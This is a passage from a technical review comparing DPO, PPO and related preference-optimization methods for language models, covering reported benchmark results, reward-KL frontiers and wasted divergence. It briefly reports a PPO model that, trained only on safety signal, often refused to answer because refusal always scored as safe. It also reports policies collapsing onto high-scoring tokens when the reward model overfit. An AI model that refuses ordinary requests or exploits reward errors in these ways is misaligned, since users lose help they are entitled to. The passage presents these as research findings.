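| Basic PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + batch of 512 | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On code, whether PPO helped at all depended on the implementation. Basic PPO solved less than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from. Xu and colleagues say the large batch helped most, although normalization gave a larger improvement on APPS, where the large batch then took PPO past the SFT model.

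On dialogue, the three changes together added only 0.012. Basic PPO was already far ahead of DPO, which scored 0.611, so PPO's lead there did not depend on the changes.

I see no obvious mistake in the 2023 sentiment baseline based on this list. The modified PPO-GT already used 1,024 responses per step, twice as many as Xu's large batch, and normalized rewards, which deals with much of the same scale problem. A moving reference would not directly improve a frontier where KL is measured from the original model. The borrowed PPO model in the 2023 dialogue test looks like a much weaker baseline, since even Xu's basic PPO made a large improvement on the same dataset, though with a stronger base model.

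### A default setting that may have hurt PPO

Another candidate is λ, which controls how PPO estimates advantages. At λ = 1, each token's advantage is the reward the response actually received minus the value function's prediction. At lower values, PPO relies more on the value function's predictions for the next few tokens. A reward model scores a response only at its end, so at λ = 0.95 a token 100 steps before the end gets just 0.6% of that score directly (0.95^100), and the rest of its signal has to come through the value function.

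*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, but came close to GRPO at λ = 1. Xu and colleagues also used λ = 1. The off-the-shelf PPO-GT of 2023 came from an open-source library, so a lower λ may have hurt its results. Movie-review continuations are short, which weakens the effect, but at λ = 0.95 a token 50 steps from the end would still receive only 8% of the reward directly. Rerunning the sentiment test at λ = 1 would show whether the setting mattered.

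### Why DPO can favor responses it never saw

Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO has a flaw that tuning cannot remove. As in Song's example, the reference model generates y₁ and y₂ equally often and never generates y₃, but here the only training pair prefers y₁ to y₂. The DPO loss is then log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, and it is minimized whenever b is zero. A policy that generates y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO's ideal solution never generates y₃, because it multiplies each reference probability by a factor and the reference probability of y₃ is zero.

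From this, Xu and colleagues prove that every ideal PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss, but not the reverse. The second half of the proof requires the reference to give y₃ zero probability. If that probability is even slightly above zero, a reward model fitted to that one pair can give y₃ any score, including one high enough to make the bad DPO policy optimal for PPO. Since language models give every string some probability, the theorem doesn't separate the two methods in practice. Any advantage for PPO has to come from how reward models generalize and from PPO measuring its KL penalty on its own samples.

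A small simulation supports that weaker claim. It used eight prompts and eight responses, with only some of the pairs labeled. DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in its training data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar errors, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from acting on them.

The effect also appeared in a language model. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The model had first been trained on Alpaca, an unrelated set of instructions, so the preference pairs differed from its own writing. After DPO, 55.4% of its responses were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Further supervised training on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs in which both were safe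 raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful.

PPO also depended on the data. When both kinds of pair were removed, it often refused to answer, because its reward model had learned only about safety and a refusal is always safe.

### How large the gap was

The main results of Xu and colleagues include DPO trained in rounds. In each round, a reward model or a set of program tests labels new responses from the current model.

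| Task | SFT | DPO | DPO in rounds | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue reward, Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS introductory, Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | not run | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS introductory, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest, best 10 of 1,000, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue result is believable but less certain than the reward scores make it look. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts. It preferred PPO's answer on 42 and DPO's on 30, and the other 28 were ties. A lead of 12 has a standard error of about 8.5, so chance could explain it. Human raters also favored PPO, by 45% to 29%.

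The code results probably understate DPO. A score of zero means that training broke the model, and Xu and colleagues report that it wrote meaningless fragments. They had trained it on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than on the model's own attempts, so the data were again mismatched. They tuned DPO's batch size but otherwise used one learning rate, and in a side experiment they tried β values only from 0.05 to 0.2. They trained PPO for 16 epochs and kept its best checkpoint on the validation set. DPO may therefore have been undertuned here, as PPO may have been in the 2023 comparison.

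In conference slides, Xu and colleagues recommend batches of at least 512 for PPO. For DPO, they recommend an extra round of supervised training on the preferred answers, followed by repeated rounds of training on fresh data.

### The same pairs for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods more evenly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They tuned both in pilot runs, trying three values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO and four from 0.01 to 0.05 for PPO. Both methods started from TÜLU 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 already trained to follow instructions, and learned from the same labeled pairs, which PPO used to train its reward model. The score is an average over six categories, drawn from 11 benchmarks of skills such as coding, math, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8.

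| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The paper's headline figures are a gain of 1.2 points in general domains, which was the widest gap and came from UltraFeedback, and a gain of up to 2.5 points in math. PPO's average lead was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points below DPO on truthfulness.

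The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues tried DPO on 14 datasets, and its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Enlarging PPO's reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 53% to 58%, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Using GSM8K's own training prompts for PPO, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, raised GSM8K accuracy to 62%.

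Reward models that scored higher in direct tests did not reliably produce better policies. One trained on more data scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, against 61.0 for the original, but the policy trained with it scored slightly lower overall (61.6 against 62.2).

Ivison's PPO used batches of 64, the size that did badly on code in Xu's experiments. Using four times as many responses per update showed no benefit, scoring 61.4 compared with 61.7 for the default. Xu's larger batch also didn't help on dialogue. Large batches may matter mostly when few responses earn any reward, as with hard programming problems, where a batch of 64 can contain almost no successes.

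Ivison and colleagues also ran into the problem with value functions that Rafailov and colleagues had predicted. When they generated 512 responses at a time and updated the policy in smaller steps, the value function learned too slowly and training became unstable until they recomputed its predictions at every step. PPO sometimes collapsed when they trained for more than one epoch. On Llama 3 8B, PPO again beat DPO, by 64.9 to 64.1 with a reward model of the same size, but one PPO run with a different mix of prompts scored 58.9, below the starting model's 61.3. Training a 13-billion-parameter model took about three days with PPO and nine hours with DPO on the same hardware.

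### What a higher peak says about the frontier

Xu and colleagues come closest to a reward-KL frontier with a table of reward at different values of β. On dialogue, PPO scored 0.705 with no penalty, 0.720 at β = 0.05, 0.718 at 0.1 and 0.629 at 0.2. DPO scored between 0.597 and 0.611 at the three nonzero values. But the same β need not produce the same KL in the two methods, and PPO's reference model changes during training, which further weakens the link between β and KL.

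Final scores still give some information about the frontier. If PPO's best model scores higher than every DPO model at any KL, then PPO is ahead at that model's KL. DPO's frontier then can't be above PPO's everywhere on that task, whereas in the sentiment test it was. But DPO could still be better at 5 nats if PPO's best model is at 50.

This inference holds only if the DPO runs found DPO's true peak. That is doubtful for Xu's code results. It is more reasonable for Ivison's, where both methods had some tuning, but the gap there is only about one point, so a small error could change the conclusion. The inference also depends on which score is used in place of the gold reward. When Ivison and colleagues lowered PPO's β, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, went up and its GSM8K accuracy went down. PPO's peak was therefore at a different β for each benchmark, and probably at a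 different KL.

### Newer methods and the same missing measurement

GRPO removes the value function, the part of PPO that gave Ivison and colleagues trouble. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that the model writes several responses to each prompt, and GRPO compares each one's reward with the group's average. Because that average is a separate baseline for each prompt, it also corrects for the offset that batch-wide normalization can only partly remove.

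*GVPO++* (2026) repeats the Reddit summarization task to compare DPO with a relative of this approach, Group Variance Policy Optimization (GVPO). It samples responses from the reference model, the arrangement that suits DPO best. GVPO scored higher on average reward, win rate and accuracy at predicting human choices. Three hired raters also judged 100 samples, and DPO received 34% of their preferences. The comparison does not list KL among its measures, and its main reward comes from the same reward model that scored the training data, so GVPO's higher reward could partly reflect that model's errors.

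Other teams have had the opposite experience. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, reports that PPO trained against the team's own reward model did not improve on DPO. The team chose a variant of DPO that penalizes any fall in the probability of preferred responses. The *StatLLaMA* (2026) team, which was specializing Llama models in statistics, tried GRPO first, found it unstable and complicated, and switched to DPO, which gave better benchmark results. Both teams also ranked the methods by final scores. They were building a product rather than testing algorithms, so their experience shows that reinforcement learning is hard to get right on a limited budget, but not how well it can perform.

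The reward model may account for some of these failures. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) compared DPO with PPO on dialogue and trained three versions of the reward model, for one, two and three epochs, because PPO was so sensitive to it. When the reward model overfitted or grew overconfident, the KL penalty stopped working and the policy collapsed into repeating high-scoring tokens. This follows from the formula for π*, where an overconfident reward model's widely spread scores have the same effect as a smaller β.

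Comparing GRPO with DPO at a matched KL would take extra care, because GRPO's KL penalty differs from PPO's. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the penalty correctly estimates KL(π‖π_ref) on fresh samples, but its gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), which mainly penalizes a policy for giving low probability to outputs the reference would produce. The same coefficient therefore sets different targets in PPO and GRPO. DeepSeek-R1's developers also replaced the reference with the latest policy at intervals during training, so the penalty did not limit the total distance from the original model.

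## How each method spends its divergence from the reference

Final scores don't measure how far each method moved the model from the reference. Two models can reach the same reward at very different KL, because some of the changes from training don't increase reward.

### Wasted divergence

Take a prompt with three possible answers. The reference model gives two good answers a probability of 0.25 each and a bad answer 0.5. A good answer earns a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, so the reference's mean reward is 0.5. Training can raise the mean to 0.9 in many ways, and they differ in cost:

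| Policy | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer | Mean reward | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Even split | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Uneven split | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| One good answer only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The even split is the optimal policy π* at β = 0.46, so no policy reaches a mean reward of 0.9 with a lower KL divergence from the reference. The last policy, π, has the same mean reward, but its divergence from the reference is 0.62 nats higher. This difference equals KL(π‖π*).

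The quantity log(π*/π_ref) equals r/β minus a constant, so it depends on an answer only through its reward. Every policy with the same mean reward as π* therefore has the same average of log(π*/π_ref), which is the minimum KL for that mean reward. The rest of a policy's KL, which I call wasted divergence, is its average of log(π/π*), or KL(π‖π*). On a frontier plot, this is the horizontal distance from the policy to the ceiling, while the shortfall identity gave the vertical distance.

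π* multiplies the probability of all equally good answers by the same factor. A policy wastes divergence whenever it treats equally good answers differently, for example by settling on one favorite or by opening every reply with the same neutral word. The waste is relative to the objective. A developer who needs one good answer and doesn't care about variety may not mind losing answer B.

Choi and colleagues trained a DPO model that achieved about half the ideal reward gain at its KL, which gives a rough idea of how much divergence can be wasted. If that KL was small enough for the square-root rule to hold, the ideal policy would need only about a quarter of the divergence for the same gain, and the other three quarters would be waste.

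### Three losses on fresh samples

Offline DPO differs from PPO in both its loss and the source of its responses, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) removed the second difference by giving every method fresh samples and the same reward model. Its "DPO" is online DPO, in which the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the DPO loss treats the first as preferred with probability σ(r₁ − r₂).

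They compared it with PPO and with their own method, Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O). P3O starts from the basic policy gradient, which raises the probability of responses that score above average. In place of PPO's value function, it uses the score of a second response to the same prompt, so the update for a pair is proportional to

(r₁ − r₂) · ∇ log [π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x)]

where each r already includes the KL penalty. Like PPO, P3O also clips the updates, so that no single batch changes the policy very much.

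Wu and colleagues prove that PPO's updates change when every answer to a prompt gains the same extra reward, until its value function has learned the new level. P3O and DPO avoid this offset problem, which Rafailov and colleagues had described in PPO, because they depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt.

Online DPO and P3O push each pair of responses in the same direction but with different strength. P3O's push is proportional to (r₁ − r₂) − βρ, and Online DPO's is proportional to σ(r₁ − r₂) − σ(βρ), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards before the penalty and ρ is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, log(π/π_ref). Both pushes are zero when βρ equals r₁ − r₂, which is true of π*.

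Before that point the two methods push differently, because σ flattens out for large differences. At the start of training, P3O pushes a pair whose rewards differ by 4 eight times as hard as a pair whose rewards differ by 0.5, while online DPO pushes it only about four times as hard. Online DPO therefore puts relatively more of its early movement into pairs with small reward differences.

This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation of their results. They argue that DPO aligns the policy with a goal, while PPO and P3O try to improve the penalized reward at every step, so DPO's intermediate policies need not have a good trade-off between reward and KL. A policy that raised all its log-ratios in proportion to the reward would be optimal for some β at every point from the reference to π*, but nothing in the DPO loss keeps training on that path. Wu and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis,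 and no experiment in the paper isolates it.

### What P3O, PPO and online DPO spent

The summarization test used Reddit posts and a 6-billion-parameter SFT model. The dialogue test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and SFT models with 1 and 6 billion parameters. Each test had its own reward model, built on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Wu and colleagues measured reward and sequence-level KL every 500 training steps, on 200 test prompts for summaries and 280 for dialogue.

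On summaries, online DPO learned faster than P3O but needed 25% more KL for the same reward. On dialogue, P3O had a higher frontier than both other methods at both model sizes. Wu and colleagues say that online DPO can reach a higher reward than PPO but uses KL less efficiently.

They also chose the checkpoint with the highest reward for each method on dialogue and reported its statistics:

| | SFT | PPO | P3O | Online DPO |
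|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1.195 | −0.613 | −0.302 | −0.298 |
| KL per response, nats | 0 | 7.02 | 9.83 | 12.01 |
| Average length, tokens | 113 | 109 | 80 | 89 |

Online DPO and P3O reached almost the same reward, but online DPO used 2.2 nats more divergence. Since P3O needed only about 9.8 nats, online DPO wasted at least 2 nats, apart from noise in the estimates. P3O's waste is unknown because the study did not estimate the ceiling.

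PPO is harder to compare with online DPO because its best checkpoint has both lower reward and lower KL. PPO gained 0.083 of reward per nat and online DPO gained 0.075, but a frontier normally flattens as KL grows, so the average gain per nat falls even for an ideal method. A concave curve through online DPO's point could pass above or below PPO's point at 7 nats. The evidence that PPO is more efficient comes from the paper's plotted curves, and the paper gives no table of their values.

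When GPT-4 judged the same dialogue checkpoints, it preferred P3O to PPO 57.0% of the time and to the SFT model 69.3% of the time. Online DPO won 49.5% of comparisons against P3O when the reward model was the judge, but 45.4% when GPT-4 was. Wu and colleagues suggest that online DPO's higher KL hurt its writing in ways the reward model missed. With 280 prompts, the standard error of a win rate would be about 3 points, so the difference between 45.4% and 50% could be due to chance.

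The vertical axis also limits the result because it shows the learned reward that all three methods were optimizing. A method that better exploits the reward model's errors would look more efficient. In a side test, a larger KL coefficient gave P3O a slightly better frontier but a lower final reward. Gao and colleagues saw a similar frontier improvement with their proxy reward, but not with the gold reward.

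The tuning favored PPO. Wu and colleagues tried five learning rates for PPO, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, and used the one with the best frontier for all three methods. They also doubled PPO's batch so that each method saw the same number of responses. Online DPO might have reached a higher reward at the same divergence with another learning rate. In a separate test, P3O's frontier was worse without clipping, and clipping helped more at higher learning rates, so large steps seem to be one reason a method gains less reward for a given divergence. Wu and colleagues were introducing P3O, so they had an interest in its winning, but the order of PPO and online DPO mattered less to them.

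### Two directions of divergence from the optimum

Wu's explanation is about how training approaches π*. Ji and colleagues argue that the DPO loss also leads to a worse final policy when a model can't represent π* exactly.

Reinforcement learning maximizes the penalized reward, which equals a constant minus β·KL(π‖π*), the same divergence that defines the shortfall from the ceiling. To analyze DPO, Ji and colleagues extend its loss from two responses to K responses sampled from the reference. A reward model gives each response a weight proportional to exp(r/β), and the policy learns to match those weights. When K is large, the weighted responses are equivalent to samples from π*, so the loss amounts to supervised fine-tuning on text from π*, which minimizes KL(π*‖π).

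Both divergences are zero only when π equals π*, so the direction doesn't affect the final result if the model can represent π* and training finds it. Otherwise the two lead to different compromises. KL(π*‖π) is large when the policy gives low probability to outputs that π* often produces, so minimizing it spreads the policy over everything π* produces. KL(π‖π*) is large when the policy often produces outputs that are rare under π*, so minimizing it can lead the policy to cover only part of π*.

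Suppose an answer has two words, each "yes" or "no", and earns a reward of 1 if they match. The reference gives all four answers equal probability. The model has to choose the second word without seeing the first. At β = 0.3 the ideal policy says "yes yes" and "no no" about 48% of the time each, which this model can't do. The best it can do under each divergence is:

| What training minimizes | Resulting policy | Mean reward | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
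|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π*‖π) | Each word is "yes" half the time | 0.50 | 0 |
| KL(π‖π*) | Each word is "yes" about 95% of the time | 0.91 | 1.01 |

In the first row, the policy matches how often π* uses each word and ends up identical to the reference, whatever β is. In the second, the policy gains 0.41 of reward but wastes about 0.62 nats, because the ceiling reaches 0.91 at 0.39 nats and the policy almost never gives one of the two good answers. (An equally good policy for this row says "no" about 95% of the time.) The KL direction that reinforcement learning uses therefore doesn't prevent waste, but it does guarantee that the waste is worthwhile, given the limits of the model.

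For any model, the policy that maximizes reward minus β times KL, among those the model can represent, has the highest reward the model can reach at that KL, for the same reason that π* lies on the ceiling. With perfect optimization, PPO's frontier would therefore be at least as good as DPO's.

The direction of PPO-GT's divergence therefore can't explain why it lost to DPO in the 2023 sentiment test. Its optimization errors must have hurt it more than minimizing KL(π*‖π) hurt DPO. The harm to DPO depends on how badly a real network represents π*. Ji and colleagues cite a proof that models writing one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of this kind. They also argue intuitively that a reward model scores a complete answer, whereas the policy has to commit to each word as it writes. Neither argument shows how large the gap between π* and the network's best approximation is for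 a movie review or a summary.

The theorem about DPO also assumes many responses per prompt and labels that carry the reward model's exact probabilities, while ordinary DPO uses two responses and a single winner. Because DPO multiplies the policy's log-ratio by β, it minimizes the divergence of a softened policy, proportional to π^β·π_ref^(1−β). At β = 0.1, a log-ratio of 10 nats in the real policy counts as 1 nat in the softened one, so a small error in the softened policy can be ten times as large in the real one.

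(Papers use the names of the two directions in opposite ways. Ji and colleagues call KL(π*‖π) the forward KL. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, call it the reverse KL and so describe DPO as minimizing the reverse KL, but their formula agrees with Ji's. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, also give the name "reverse" to the divergence that starts from the optimum.)

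*f-PO* treats the two KL directions as members of a larger family of divergences between π and π*, each of which gives a loss for preference pairs. The variant that did best on its benchmarks used an α-divergence rather than either KL direction. Those benchmarks measure answer quality, so they don't show which divergence leads to the least waste.

### EXO against DPO and PPO

Efficient exact optimization (EXO), from Ji and colleagues, minimizes KL(π‖π*) without reinforcement learning. Like their extended DPO, it takes K responses from the reference and compares two sets of weights over them, one from the reward model and one from the policy's log-ratios. Unlike extended DPO, it reverses the direction of the divergence between the two sets. For ordinary preference pairs, EXO gives the winner a weight of 0.999 and the loser 0.001, since a weight of zero would make the divergence infinite.

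The change of direction affects which pairs matter most in training. The table gives the size of each loss's push on a pair, worked out from the two formulas, where the scaled gap is β times the gap between the log-ratios:

| Scaled gap | How the policy ranks the pair | DPO's push | EXO's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Clearly wrong | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0 | No preference | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| 3 | Clearly right | 0.05 | 0.18 |

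DPO updates the policy most strongly on pairs where the policy heavily favors the rejected response, whereas EXO does so on pairs where the policy favors neither response. EXO makes relatively weak updates for preferred responses to which the policy assigns almost no probability.

The main test repeated the movie-review task with GPT-2-large. Ji and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier as the true reward and used it to label the pairs. All methods used a sampling temperature of 0.8. They measured reward and KL on 512 prompts with four continuations each.

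EXO had the best frontier, both when it learned directly from pairs and when it learned from a reward model. With pairs alone, it beat DPO by a large margin. Using a reward model and four responses per prompt improved DPO, but going from four responses to eight made its frontier worse. Ji and colleagues see this as support for their theory, because more responses bring the loss closer to KL(π*‖π), and if that is the wrong target, a better approximation to it should hurt. EXO's frontier stabilized as the number of responses grew. The evidence is suggestive, but it rests on the single change from four responses to eight.

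They also drew 256 continuations of a given prompt from the reference and estimated how much each trained policy had raised or lowered their probability. EXO followed the optimal policy closely on the continuations that the reference was most likely to write. DPO gave too much probability to the unlikely ones, which would waste divergence. But a policy several nats from the reference mostly writes text that 256 reference samples will not contain, so this test covers only part of what the policy does.

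The three frontier studies differ in ways that affect how DPO and PPO compare:

| | Sentiment test by Rafailov and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Movie reviews | Summaries and dialogue | Movie reviews |
| DPO's responses | Fixed pairs | Fresh samples | Fixed pairs, or 4 to 8 responses from the reference |
| PPO's training reward | Learned, and the true classifier | Learned | Learned |
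| Vertical axis | The true classifier | The learned reward | The true classifier, in log odds |
| PPO tuning | Two implementations, four target KLs | Five learning rates | 15 trials |
| DPO against PPO | DPO higher at every KL | Online DPO reaches more reward, with more KL | No ranking in the text |

Ji and colleagues' movie-review study closely resembles the 2023 one, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier ranking of DPO and PPO, because they discuss only EXO's lead over the other methods. Their PPO also had only a learned reward, so they did not test the most surprising part of the 2023 result, that DPO beat PPO even when PPO had the true reward.

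The units of the reward would complicate a comparison of the two plots anyway. A classifier's log odds keep rising after nearly every review is positive. Moving from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of being positive adds 2.3 to the log odds but less than 0.01 to the probability. A method that keeps making positive reviews more positive therefore looks inefficient on a plot of probability but efficient on a plot of log odds. Ji and colleagues also plot the probability against KL in an appendix.

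On real human preferences, they trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models and had GPT-4 compare the outputs with the preferred responses in each dataset:

| Method | Learned from | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | 30.5% | 37.0% |
| EXO | Pairs | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| DPO, four responses | Reward model | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| PPO | Reward model | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| EXO, four responses | Reward model | 64.0% | 60.0% |
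| Best-of-128 | Reward model | 60.0% | 63.0% |

PPO beat ordinary DPO on both tasks, the reverse of the 2023 summarization result. Which method wins evidently depends on who runs them. Ji and colleagues gave PPO 10 rounds of tuning on these datasets, while DPO used the same settings as EXO. Each win rate comes from 100 prompts, so the 3-point gap on dialogue between PPO and the reward-model version of DPO means little. Against the SFT model's answers, that version of DPO had a higher win rate than PPO, 75.5% to 66.5%.

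The table doesn't include KL, but the best-of-n formula gives an upper bound of 3.86 nats for best-of-128, which beat PPO and DPO on both tasks. If the PPO and DPO models moved further than that from the reference, part of the extra divergence was wasted.

### Why the preferred responses become less likely

Developers can track the average of log(π/π_ref) on the preferred responses during training. In DPO runs it often falls below zero, which means the model has become less likely to write the answers people chose. A short derivation shows that this fall is usually unavoidable, so it isn't necessarily a sign that DPO is wasting divergence.

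Let p_w be the distribution that the preferred responses come from. For any policy π,

average of log(π/π_ref) over preferred responses = KL(p_w‖π_ref) − KL(p_w‖π)

Many developers fit the reference model to the preferred responses before running DPO, as Ji and colleagues did for dialogue. If the fit is good, p_w is close to π_ref. The first term on the right is then close to zero and the second is close to KL(π_ref‖π), which leaves

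average of log(π/π_ref) over preferred responses ≈ −KL(π_ref‖π)

If the reference fits the chosen responses perfectly, the average change in their log-probability equals −KL(reference ‖ policy). A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and falls as soon as the policy changes. Even if the fit is imperfect, no other weights can raise the chosen responses' average log-probability as long as the reference is the network's best fit to them. DPO still lowers its loss by making the log-probability of the rejected responses fall further.

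The result is slightly different when both responses in a pair resemble the reference's own. This is the case in the sentiment test, where the reference wrote both, and roughly so in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, whose SFT model had trained on both. The average log-ratio over all the responses is then −KL(π_ref‖π). If the average log-ratio of the preferred responses exceeds that of the rejected ones by ρ, the preferred ones average ρ/2 − KL(π_ref‖π). With a gap of 6 nats and a KL(π_ref‖π) of 5 nats, the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls by 2 nats and that of the rejected ones by 8. The preferred responses' average rises only if KL(π_ref‖π) is less than half the gap.

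A fall in average log-probability on the reference's own answers doesn't show that a policy has wasted divergence. In the example with three answers, the even split wastes none, yet its average log-ratio on the reference's answers is −0.51, because the policy has to write the bad answer less often and the reference wrote it half the time.

A small fall in the log-probability of the dataset responses doesn't show that a policy is efficient either. In the counterexample by Song and colleagues, DPO moves about 10% of its probability to a response that the reference almost never generates. The dataset responses lose only 0.1 nats on average, but the realized KL is 4.4 nats, and all of it is wasted if the new response is no better than the old ones.

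The likelihood curve and the frontier plot measure divergence in opposite directions. The likelihood curve reflects KL(π_ref‖π), which grows when the policy stops writing what the reference wrote. The frontier plot uses the realized KL(π‖π_ref), which grows when the policy writes what the reference would not. Tang and colleagues found that the likelihood of the preferred responses fell most sharply in offline training, which shows that the offline policies had moved further from the dataset's text. Those policies also had a lower win rate at the same realized KL, which is evidence that they used their divergence less efficiently. The researchers could measure this only by sampling from the policies.
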